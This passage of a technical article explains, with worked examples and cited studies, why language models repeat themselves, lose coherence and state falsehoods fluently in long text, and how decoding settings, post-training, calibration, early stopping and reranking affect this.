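With $e = 0.01$, this gives 37% for 100 tokens and 0.7% for 500 tokens, about a page. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) credit this form of the argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who concluded in 2023 that such models were doomed. Yet current post-trained models write many pages of coherent text, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for them.

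Arbuzov and colleagues reply that tokens are not equally important. They separate $k$ key tokens, such as facts and logical connectives, from the rest, which grammar and the preceding words largely determine:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

About 9% of tokens depend meaningfully on distant context, according to one cited measurement. A 500-token text would have about 45 such tokens. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors elsewhere are negligible, the whole text is right 64% of the time.

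Dividing the tokens into two groups helps only if most errors are harmless, like replacing a word with a synonym. The original example had an average of five errors in 500 tokens. If all five fell on the 45 key tokens, the chance of a correct text would be 0.5%, slightly lower than before. For long texts, the chance also depends on how the number of key tokens grows. The table extends the example to 5,000 tokens, with a 1% error rate on key tokens and none elsewhere.

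| Growth in key tokens | Key tokens in 5,000 | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 450 | 1% |
| With the square root of length | 142 | 24% |
| None after the first 45 | 45 | 64% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the length of the text, because even a book-length argument needs a limited number of critical decisions. That is plausible for an argument, but less so for a list of dates. The 9% figure doesn't settle the question, since a constant share of key tokens would still give exponential decay. The figure also counts tokens that depend on distant context, which aren't necessarily the ones where a mistake makes the text false. As Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has measured the number of key tokens and the two error rates on the same benchmark.

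Errors aren't independent either, which can help or hurt. If a model gives someone the wrong birthplace, later sentences may stay consistent with it and be wrong too. For the same average number of errors, clustering leaves more texts with no errors and puts more errors in the rest. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) think that base models probably do worse than the simple formula predicts, because each error leads to more. But models sometimes correct themselves a few sentences later, which the formula doesn't account for.

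Users can also take advantage of errors that differ from sample to sample. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a method that raised accuracy on a test of school mathematics by 17.9 percentage points by drawing several solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer. This works when the solutions go wrong in different places, but not when the model lacks a fact and gets it wrong every time.

The exponential formula still fits tasks where every token matters, such as copying a long password. For ordinary prose, it gives no good reason to expect a fixed limit on length.

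### Loops

Repetition is the opposite failure to rising entropy. The model gives one next token such a high probability that it keeps repeating the same phrase. Loops are most common under greedy decoding, although you might expect the most likely tokens to produce normal text.

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) explains this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most likely sequence of 20 flips is 20 heads, but its probability is only 0.08%. The probability of getting 13, 14 or 15 heads is more than 53%. Anyone who saw 20 heads in a row would suspect that the coin lands heads more than 70% of the time. Human writing likewise regularly includes mildly surprising words, and a text with none of them is unusual.

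That explains why greedy text is dull, but not why it repeats. Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, watched repetition develop during training. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Early on, its top prediction was a token that had already appeared in the passage at about 90% of positions. It learned to predict new tokens only gradually. At the point where developers would usually stop, because the loss on unseen text had begun to rise, it still predicted repeats too often. Training further reduced the repetition but made the text less coherent with the prompt. (Later work on deliberate overfitting goes by the name of hyperfitting.)

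The model overpredicted repeats even when it was reading human text, so exposure bias can't be the whole cause of the repetition. But it may explain why loops last, because every repeat gives the model another example to copy.

Guan and Huang also found that GPT-2 used about 160 tokens of context to predict a repeated token but only about 50 to predict a new one. They suspected that the model loops because it hasn't learned how one sentence leads to a different one. To test this, they trained three copies on 20,000 examples each and had them write greedily. The copy trained on ordinary passages fell into loops in 60% of its texts. The second, trained on sentences in random order, which often shared common words, looped in 96%. The third, trained on random sentences that had almost no words in common with their neighbours, looped in 1.7%. The training text therefore has a large effect on looping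 in a model this small, though larger models may behave differently.

### What temperature and top-p cut

People who generate text usually deal with both failures by drawing tokens at random, which breaks up loops, while making unlikely tokens rarer, which prevents derailing. Temperature does this smoothly. At temperature $\tau$, the program draws token $v$ with probability

$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/\tau}}$$

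Below 1, this raises the probability of likely tokens and lowers that of unlikely ones. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, makes a sharp cut. The program sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, removes all the others and rescales what is left. (Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens instead, however certain or uncertain the model is.)

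For example, suppose one token has a probability of 0.6, another has 0.3, and 10,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. Each of the 10,000 is very unlikely, but one of them comes up every ten tokens on average. If every position looked like this, a text of 100 tokens would avoid them all only 0.003% of the time. A temperature of 0.8 reduces their combined share from 10% to 0.7%, which raises the chance of avoiding them to 47%. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes them.

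Many of those 10,000 tokens would have been mistakes, but some would have been surnames, technical terms or a good joke. Cao and colleagues measure how well a model covers the range of human writing by its log loss on human text, which is low when the coverage is full. When they lowered the temperature of base models from 1.0 towards 0.8, the entropy fell and the log loss rose. The temperature at which the two matched was similar for models of all sizes, as one would expect if the models drift at similar rates. Top-p affects the log loss more drastically, because the truncated model gives a whole human document a probability of zero if it contains even one word that top-p removes.

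Truncation can also reverse the trend in entropy. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) sampled from Llama base models at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, and found that entropy usually fell as the text got longer. Cao and colleagues had found that it rose when they sampled without truncation. Truncation probably accounts for the difference, because it removes the rare tokens that start the derailment in the rare-token model. Yang and colleagues also replaced part of the models' text with random tokens. Entropy jumped, then fell again as the models continued from their own output.

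Base models' scores depend heavily on these settings. On science and mathematics questions, the base version of Llama-3-70B scored 78.0 at temperature 0.6 with top-p at 0.9, and 63.5 at temperature 1.0 with no truncation. The post-trained version fell only from 78.5 to 75.9. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54.0 to 37.0 as a base model and from 63.0 to 50.5 after post-training, so post-training doesn't always remove the sensitivity.

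The best setting also depends on the task. On school mathematics problems, Ahmed and Singh got 79% of answers right with greedy decoding and 74% with top-p at 0.9, presumably because such problems have one correct answer and variety only adds mistakes. For stories, they got good results with top-k and top-p sampling, but raising the temperature to 1.5 without truncation turned almost all of them into gibberish.

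### What post-training does to variety

Post-training usually lowers entropy much more than these settings do. Yang and colleagues measured this with the branching factor, the exponential of the entropy per token, which is roughly the number of next tokens the model is effectively choosing among. Post-trained models' branching factors were two to five times lower than those of their base models. At the start of a reply, the drop could be tenfold, from about 12 to 1.2.

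Supervised finetuning and preference training both lower the branching factor, but which lowers it more differs between two sizes of OLMo 2. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised finetuning cut it by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, supervised finetuning cut it by 14.9% and preference training by 25.6%.

Some of this certainty is already available in the base model. Yang and colleagues had the base Llama-3-70B write answers, and whenever it was unsure of the next token, a small post-trained model supplied one word. Most of these words came near the beginning of the answer, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. An assistant-like opening seems to narrow down the type of document, as headers and titles do.

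Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning involves the same trade-off as temperature. It lowered the entropy of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models but raised their log loss on human text, and some of the largest models ended up with too little entropy. Llama 3 showed the opposite pattern, which the team suspects is due to a problem with the tokenizer settings.

Post-trained models also reuse particular phrases. Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts from each of several base models and versions trained on human preferences. They used stricter truncation for the base models so that the variety of words was about equal. On average, the most common run of ten words or word pieces appeared in 60 of a post-trained model's 100 answers to a prompt. About a quarter shared a run of 25, roughly a sentence. When Llama 2 70B Chat compared Python with JavaScript, nearly all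 its answers contained several of the same long phrases in the same order, with different text between them. The base model's answers had no such structure.

Li and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans and suggest that they work as an implicit outline, so a model that reliably reaches a familiar sentence is less likely to drift before it gets there. Consistent with this, when the post-trained models read their own text, they gave their top token an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. On human text, the post-trained models were slightly less certain than the base models.

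The evidence that anchor phrases keep a text coherent is indirect, because the team didn't remove the phrases to see whether the answers became less coherent. The prompts may also explain part of the contrast, since a base model can continue a bare question as several kinds of document, and these would have few sentences in common.

The loss of variety matters most when there is no single right answer. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models came fairly close to giving each number equally often, while Meta's post-trained versions answered 7 most of the time. When the models wrote sequences of ten numbers, those from the base models typically contained three repeats, as random sequences do, while those from the post-trained models usually contained none.

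Post-trained models were also easier to beat at rock paper scissors. Against an opponent that could see the model's probabilities, the 70-billion-parameter base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's post-trained version won 17% and lost 67%. In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original but tended to find the post-trained models' poems more pleasant. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites work that found similar outputs from dozens of models across different developers and called the effect an "Artificial Hivemind".

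### Calibration without the loss

Temperature, truncation and post-training all reduce entropy at the cost of a higher log loss. Braverman and colleagues proved that this isn't inevitable. Instead of adjusting one token at a time, they apply the temperature to complete texts:

$$\hat{p}_\alpha(y) = \frac{\hat{p}(y)^{1+\alpha}}{Z_\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is an adjustable setting, unrelated to the exponent for word frequencies, and $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Now choose the $\alpha$ that gives the lowest log loss on human text. At that point the derivative of the loss is zero, which works out as

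$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}[-\log \hat{p}(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat{p}_\alpha}[-\log \hat{p}(y)]$$

Multiplying both sides by $1+\alpha$ and adding $\log Z_\alpha$ turns the left side into the log loss of the adjusted model and the right side into its entropy, so the adjusted model is calibrated. Its loss also can't exceed the original's, because $\alpha = 0$ was one of the options.

Ordinary temperature lowers the probability of every unlikely token, even a harmless rare surname. Adjusting the probabilities of complete texts also accounts for what is likely to follow each token, so it can keep the surname and avoid a word that leads to gibberish. But $Z_\alpha$ is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{47}$ possible texts of just ten tokens.

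Cao and colleagues replaced this sum with a prediction of future entropy, the model's total uncertainty about the rest of the text if it picks a given token. Their procedure lowers the probability of tokens that lead to high future entropy. They proved that if someone can train accurate predictors of future entropy, the procedure calibrates the model in a feasible number of steps without raising its log loss. They describe the form they analysed as impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

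Ahmed and Singh built an approximation called EPIC that needs less computation. It looks only a few tokens ahead (four in one test) and skips candidates that can't be chosen. Its entropy stayed closer to the target than the usual methods' did. A language model acting as judge picked EPIC's stories over those from a well-tuned truncation method 58% of the time, compared with 54% for top-k sampling's stories. EPIC got 85% of the mathematics problems right, and greedy decoding got 79%. All the mathematics scores are multiples of 1/82, so the test may have had as few as 82 questions, in which case EPIC led by five.

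## Why base models state false things fluently

Rising entropy explains why some text becomes incoherent, but many false statements occur in fluent text. The base model that invented rugby clubs for Steve Cummins wrote in the usual style of a sports biography. One cause is that the training text contains errors, which models reproduce. But *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a good enough predictor would write falsehoods even if every statement in its training text were true.

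### Facts that appear once

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that you can't work out from a rule. It doesn't concern facts like 17 being less than 252,395, which you can work out without ever having seen the comparison.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, all true. Of these, 800 are about celebrities whose birthdays appear repeatedly, and 200 are about people who appear only once. To estimate how often the next birthday statement will be about someone new, remove one of the 1,000 at random. There is a 20% chance that it is one of the 200, in which case the other 999 contain nothing about that person. So about 20% of further birthday statements should be about people whose birthdays aren't in the training text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

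A model that matches the frequencies of real text will therefore make about 20% of its birthday statements about people whose birthdays it has never seen. In these statements, it writes a date because it has learned that a date comes next, and it is wrong 364 times out of 365. About 19.9% of all its birthday statements are therefore false. The false statements look like the true ones because the sentence follows a pattern and only the date is arbitrary.

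The 20% estimate covers birthdays missing from the training data, not the 200 that appear in it once. Facts that appear once, known as singletons, are used only to estimate how many are missing, so the estimate would still be 20% if a model memorised all 200 birthdays. If the model also forgets some of the 200, it makes further errors.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99% over training sets of $n$ documents:

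$$\text{false rate} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{singletons}}{n} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The bound assumes that each document states at most one fact, that the training text contains only truths, that possible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. The paper's example is who ate what for lunch, where and why, which allows so many possible falsehoods that the third term is negligible. For birthdays there are only 364 falsehoods per fact, so the third term is 82 percentage points and the bound is useless.

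Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a version that does work for birthdays. It also allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know", which doesn't count as an error:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. The miscalibration is $\delta$, and $W$ is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest (364 for birthdays). With a singleton rate of 20% and a hundred million examples, the minimum share of false answers is 18.0% minus $\delta$. With only a million examples, the minimum falls to 7.7% minus $\delta$.

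No one can raise the bound much in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated program that mostly repeats facts from its training text and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. The program would be useless as a language model, but its rate of false statements is no higher than the singleton rate, so calibration alone doesn't force a higher one.

### Why training leads to guessing

A model could avoid these errors by repeating only statements from its training text. But then it would give every new true statement a probability of zero, and its log loss on new text would be infinite. The miscalibration term measures the size of this kind of departure from the frequencies of real text.

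Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that ordinary training keeps miscalibration low. Take all the statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and call this set $A$. Let $\hat{p}(A)$ be the total probability that the model gives them and $p(A)$ their share of real text. Now multiply the model's probabilities for $A$ by a factor $s$ and rescale everything so that it adds up to one. At $s = 1$, the derivative of the log loss is

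$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds} = \hat{p}(A) - p(A)$$

and $\delta$ is the absolute value of this. If the model gives $A$ a probability of 0.7 and real text gives it 0.6, slightly lowering the model's probabilities for $A$ reduces the loss. Training should therefore close the gap, as long as the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

The evidence on calibration in real models is limited. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Choosing among four letters is much simpler than writing statements freely, though, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the kind of calibration they define is infeasible to measure for many models.

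### Why it doesn't write "I don't know"

A base model with no information about a person's birthday still tends to give a date after "was born on", because a date almost always follows those words in the training text. Writers who don't know the date usually leave out the sentence, so their ignorance rarely appears in the text. Kalai and Vempala similarly point out that documents seldom break off a sentence with "actually never mind, I have no idea", so a good predictor seldom does so either.

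Log loss penalises a model for giving probability to admissions of ignorance that real documents don't contain. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of 5.90 when it predicts the date. If it moved half of that probability to "an unknown date", and real documents never continued that way, its loss would rise by 0.69 each time. Training therefore pushes the probability of an admission down to its frequency in the text. You would expect a base model to write "date of birth unknown" more often about a medieval monk than about a footballer.

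The model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty, but a reader never sees them. The sampling program picks one date and prints it like any other text. Greedy decoding doesn't help, because it prints the most likely date even if the model gives that date a probability of only 0.3%.

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but it doesn't always work. Kalai and colleagues asked the post-trained DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame the way developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. They suggest telling the model that a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points and an abstention loses none. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above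 $t$. For example, a threshold of 90% means a penalty of nine points.

### From writing statements to classifying them

The 2025 paper also gives a more general explanation, which covers errors beyond those about arbitrary facts. It compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn as they occur in real text, and half are errors, drawn uniformly from the set $\mathcal{E}$ of all plausible errors. A base model can take this test if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of the test it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and err for the share of errors among the statements it writes itself. Then

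$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements. A model that can't tell valid statements from errors must therefore write errors.

The proof starts with the errors that the model accepts. Each has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so their share of all errors is at most the probability that the model writes one of them. The share of real text that the model rejects is at most $\delta$ more than the total probability it gives to the statements it rejects. The errors among those statements count towards err, and the valid ones have a total probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, because each has at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Errors and real text each make up half of the test, so the two shares add up to twice $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, and rearranging gives the inequality.

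In the birthday example, 20% of the true statements are about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model can't tell these from false statements, so it does best by rejecting them all. True statements make up half the test, so it gets 10% of the whole test wrong. Doubling this and subtracting 1/364 gives a lower bound on the error rate of 19.7% minus the miscalibration.

The inequality assumes that the training text contains only valid statements. It is useful only when plausible errors far outnumber valid statements and miscalibration is low. It doesn't depend on the network's architecture or on predicting one token at a time, so a different architecture wouldn't avoid the problem.

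Classifiers also fail when a pattern exists but the model is too weak to capture it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but both prompts end in "out of", so the model can't distinguish them and is wrong at least half the time.

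In a more recent case, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted letters. It gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3 in ten trials, although there is only one. The model reads the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Rare facts did not cause this error, because the prompt contained the information needed to answer.

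### Where the singleton bound stops

Letter counts and sums are systematic facts, because a rule determines them. The singleton bound doesn't apply to them, and a model that has learned the rule needn't make any errors.

The bound is also weak for facts that the training text repeats, such as the titles of published papers. Authors, universities and indexes all list these papers, so most titles should appear several times. Language models are notorious for making up references, and in 2023 a US court fined lawyers $5,000 after they submitted made-up cases. Kalai and Vempala conclude that the singleton rate probably doesn't explain false references to books and articles, and suggest that models may have too little capacity to store every title. The bound also leaves out errors that may occur when a model has stored a fact but doesn't recall it when it writes.

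The bound applies to models that imitate the training text well, as base models are trained to do. It does not make falsehoods inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This program never states a falsehood, but it predicts text very poorly.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is probably the least realistic. Someone called Giuseppe Rossi is more likely to come from Palermo than from Oslo, so a guess about his birthplace can be better than random. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) studies scientific discoveries without that assumption. Discoveries are also true statements missing from the training text, and under the original assumptions a model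 would have almost no chance of writing one.

They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data makes plausible without settling. If a proportion $\gamma$ of the frontier statements that a model writes are true, its ratio of discoveries to falsehoods there is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.5$, the model writes one falsehood for every discovery. In experiments with chemical formulas and DNA sequences, Uzunoglu and colleagues found that models made more discoveries when more of their training facts were singletons. So when the facts have some structure, a high singleton rate doesn't guarantee an equally high error rate. For birthdays, $\gamma$ is 1/365 and the original bound is a good approximation.

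### Testing the bound on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. Each model then generated 10,000 new records. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%.

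The slope was only about half because miscalibration rose too, and the bound subtracts it. The result supports the predicted direction, but shows that the singleton rate alone isn't a good estimate of the error rate. When Miao and Kearns tried to fit exact coefficients, the values varied with the model and the data.

They then finetuned four small language models on 10,000 made-up biographies. Datasets with fewer singletons again led to fewer false statements. The bound also implies that a miscalibrated model could make fewer errors, so they repeated some training examples to make the models overconfident about them. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times at the end of training, the false rate of T5-Small fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same.

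T5 has a different architecture from the base models in the previous sections, though. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer to those models, the same repetition at the end of training made false statements more common. Repeating examples at the start reduced false statements, but only by 8–10%. The method may also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often. It isn't yet a practical remedy for large base models, but it shows that reducing a model's false statements can mean making it a less faithful predictor.

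### Five hundred biographies

The theory predicts how many statements will be false, but not where in a text they will appear. Spataru and colleagues measured where they appear, using models from 2023 and earlier. They gave the base model LLaMa2-70B the names of 500 people, each in the prompt "This is a Wikipedia article about [name]. [name]". The model wrote up to 500 tokens about each person at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9. A post-trained copy of the model then split each text into short single facts, and an automatic pipeline checked these against Wikipedia.

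The texts had 44 facts on average, and 44.6% of these were correct. The errors include more than confabulation, since the pipeline also marks a true fact as wrong if it is irrelevant. For example, "Mariah Carey is a singer" counts as an error in a biography of the rapper Iggy Azalea. The pipeline also counts the trivial fact "Iggy Azalea was born" as correct.

To measure whether the correct facts came first, the team defined a semantic drift score. Let $s_i$ be 1 if fact $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $N$ be the number of facts. Then

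$$\text{SD} = \max_k \; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i + \frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}(1 - s_i)\right)$$

For each possible split of the text, the formula averages the share of correct facts before the split and the share of wrong facts after it. The split with the highest average is the drift point, and that average is the score. In the paper's example, the drift point comes after the eighth fact. Before it, 88% of the facts are correct, and after it, 78% are wrong, so the score is 0.83. A text scores 1 if all its correct facts come before all its wrong ones.

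The average score of the 500 texts was 0.78. The first tenth of the facts contained 37% of the drift points. Only 34 texts, fewer than 7%, had ten correct facts before the first wrong one.

Spataru and colleagues describe three types of drift. The first two are loops, like the one about Queen Suthida, and inventions, like Cummins's career. The third is the hardest to notice, because the model writes a good long passage and then adds false details that have some connection with the truth. For example, it wrote that the actor Matthew Perry studied at the University of Southern California and belonged to the Sigma Chi fraternity. Perry had intended to enrol at the university, the same phrase about the fraternity appears in his father's Wikipedia article, and a Phil Perry did belong to Sigma Chi.

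### How much of the score is chance

Spataru and colleagues expect a text with no clear separation to score around 0.5. But the score uses the best split, and even randomly ordered facts usually have one split that looks good.

Four facts, two correct and two wrong, can come in six orders. With at least one fact on each side of the split, one order scores 1.00, three score 0.83, one scores 0.50 and one scores 0.17. A completely random order therefore scores 0.69 on average.

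Longer texts also have this problem. Suppose a text has 44 facts, 20 of them correct, including the first. If we split the text after the first fact, the only fact before the split is correct, and 24 of the 43 facts after it are wrong. This split scores 0.78, the study's average, whatever the order of the other facts.

Early drift points can arise by chance in the same way, because two or three facts can easily be all correct or all wrong. The team also tried requiring up to five facts on each side, and reports that the scores changed only slightly and the peak stayed in the first tenth. Another reason for caution is that average scores barely varied across nine models, from 0.76 to 0.79, while accuracy ranged from 25% for Falcon-7B to 54% for the post-trained GPT-4.

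Spataru and colleagues also ran a permutation test, which does allow for the choice of the best split. They shuffled the facts 1,000 times in each text that scored at least 0.75, about 40% of the total. On average, less than 2% of the shuffles scored as high as the original order according to the body of the paper, or less than 0.02% according to the appendix. Either figure would be strong evidence that the order of facts in these texts isn't random.

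We can't infer anything about the other 60% of texts from the test. Spataru and colleagues also don't give the average score of shuffled texts, which the 0.78 should be compared with. It seems safe to say that a large minority of the biographies went from mostly correct to mostly wrong, but not that the typical one did.

### Why later facts are less accurate

More recent work confirms that accuracy falls as a text goes on, although most of it uses post-trained models. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. About 94.5% of the facts were correct in 100-word biographies and 90.5% in 500-word ones. For descriptions of things other than people, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

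The same pattern appears when a model describes an image. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) examines 1,500 captions by LLaVA-1.5, a post-trained model that takes images as well as text. In the first claim of a caption, 4.1% of the objects mentioned were not in the picture. This rose to 6.8% in the second claim, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth onwards. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that errors in summaries of long documents are also concentrated towards the end.

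A common explanation is that errors build on earlier errors, and *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) describes the pattern this way. Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by changing a detail in the first sentence of a biography, such as the date of birth, and having GPT-4o write the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct facts.

| | First sentence | Second sentence | All after the first |
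|---|---|---|---|
| Original opening | 97.1 | 92.0 | 90.8 |
| Altered opening | 83.0 | 91.5 | 91.2 |

The false opening had almost no effect on the rest of the biography. In the unaltered biographies, a fact was slightly more likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), but facts further apart showed no clear link. Length alone didn't matter either. When the model wrote about someone's early life and then their career, the career section was about 92.5% correct however long the early-life section was.

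Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can reliably recall. To test this, they compared 400-word texts about one part of a person's life with texts that spent 200 words on each of two parts. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% with one topic per text and 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%. With two topics, the model could finish each one before it reached the obscure details.

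This fits the singleton account. A biography normally opens with the person's occupation and best-known work, which many documents repeat, and only later gives schools and dates, which may appear in one document or none. The same account may also explain much of the early drift in LLaMa2-70B's biographies, because many of the 500 people were obscure.

The experiment doesn't rule out a snowball effect in base models. GPT-4o made few errors to begin with, and a birthday that is wrong by a year is little reason for the rest of the text to change. A base model that has just written that a rugby player was an astronaut might well go on to describe a space mission. Running out of facts is also a less natural explanation for the summaries, since a long document should have plenty left to report.

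### Stopping early and choosing again

If a text gets less accurate as it goes on, cutting it short should make what remains more accurate. Spataru and colleagues first calculated the effect of stopping the model exactly at the drift point. Finding that point requires checking every fact, so this "oracle" isn't usable in practice. They then tried two stopping rules that are.

The rule that needs less computation ends the text as soon as the end-of-document token is among the model's five most likely next tokens. The other has the model write three more versions of each biography and compares every sentence with the most similar sentence in each version. Made-up details usually change from version to version, so low similarity suggests that a sentence may be made up. This rule stops the text when a sentence's inconsistency score is more than 50% higher than the first sentence's.

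Consistency was a better guide to accuracy than the model's uncertainty within a single text. Over 4,516 sentences, the inconsistency score had a correlation of −0.41 with accuracy, while the average entropy of a sentence had hardly any. This is probably because the average includes uncertainty about wording as well as facts, and a model can be unsure how to phrase something true.

They also used consistency to choose between sentences, a method called reranking. The model writes five candidates for each sentence, and the program keeps the most consistent one that hasn't appeared before. The table shows the average results per biography, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

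| Method | Facts | Accuracy | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9 | 44.6% | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| Oracle stop at the drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Stop when the end token is in the top five | 14.5 | 58.0% | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Stop when consistency falls | 13.4 | 67.6% | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Reranking | 40.2 | 53.3% | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| Reranking and consistency stop | 17.1 | 67.2% | 11.5 | 5.6 |

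Even the oracle loses 58% of the correct facts, because many come after the drift point. The consistency rule loses slightly fewer but leaves more than twice as many errors. Stopping early is therefore worth it when stating something false does more harm than omitting something true, as with medical advice.

Reranking is the only method in the table that reduces wrong facts without losing correct ones. It still leaves almost 19 wrong facts in each biography, and it takes much more computation because the model has to write five versions of every sentence plus the texts for comparison.

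The team also let LLaMa2-70B send questions to Atlas, a separate model that looks up answers in documents. With one question per biography, accuracy was 43.9%, slightly lower than with no intervention. With unlimited questions it was 54.4%, but the texts were less than half as long and 54 of the 500 contained no facts. Stopping early produced texts of similar length with accuracy about ten points higher. The model sent many unnecessary questions and handled wrong answers from Atlas poorly. Sometimes it finished the biography and began a new paragraph about how to make API calls, the technical name for these requests. It had learned the format from a single example in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about models trained to use such tools.

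The gains were smaller outside biographies. On 5,000 Wikipedia topics, reranking raised one measure of agreement with the real article from 19.5 to 20.8, but the end-token rule lowered it to 12.7. Either method raised another measure, based on questions and answers, from 30.9 to about 36.6. Checking for consistency also can't catch a popular myth repeated in the training text, because all the versions will probably agree on it.

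## What models know but do not say

The singleton account explains errors about facts a model never learned. To tell these apart from errors about facts it has stored, researchers need tests that don't rely only on what the model writes.

### Three tests of knowledge

The simplest test of what a model knows is a production test, in which the model writes an answer to a question and someone checks it. A ranking test gives the model a list of possible answers and checks whether it scores the right ones above the wrong ones. The scores can be the probabilities the model gives to each answer, so this test can detect a right answer that the sampling program almost never draws.

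A probe reads the model's activations instead. Researchers run the model on many questions with an answer attached to each, record the activations, and train a small classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones. The classifier is usually linear. With activations $h$, learned weights $v$ and a learned constant $b$, it computes

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training the probe doesn't change the language model. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain some information that correlates with whether an answer is correct. The probe's scores can also rank answers, so they can be compared directly with the model's output probabilities.

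### Right answers that never appear

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built a definition of knowledge on ranking. Let $C$ be the correct answers to a question $q$, including different wordings, and $I$ the plausible incorrect ones. For a scoring method $S$,

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|C|\,|I|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{i \in I} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,c) > S(q,i)\right]$$

$K$ is the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every score based on its output probabilities. In practice, the team tried three output scores: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model judges the answer correct when asked to check it.

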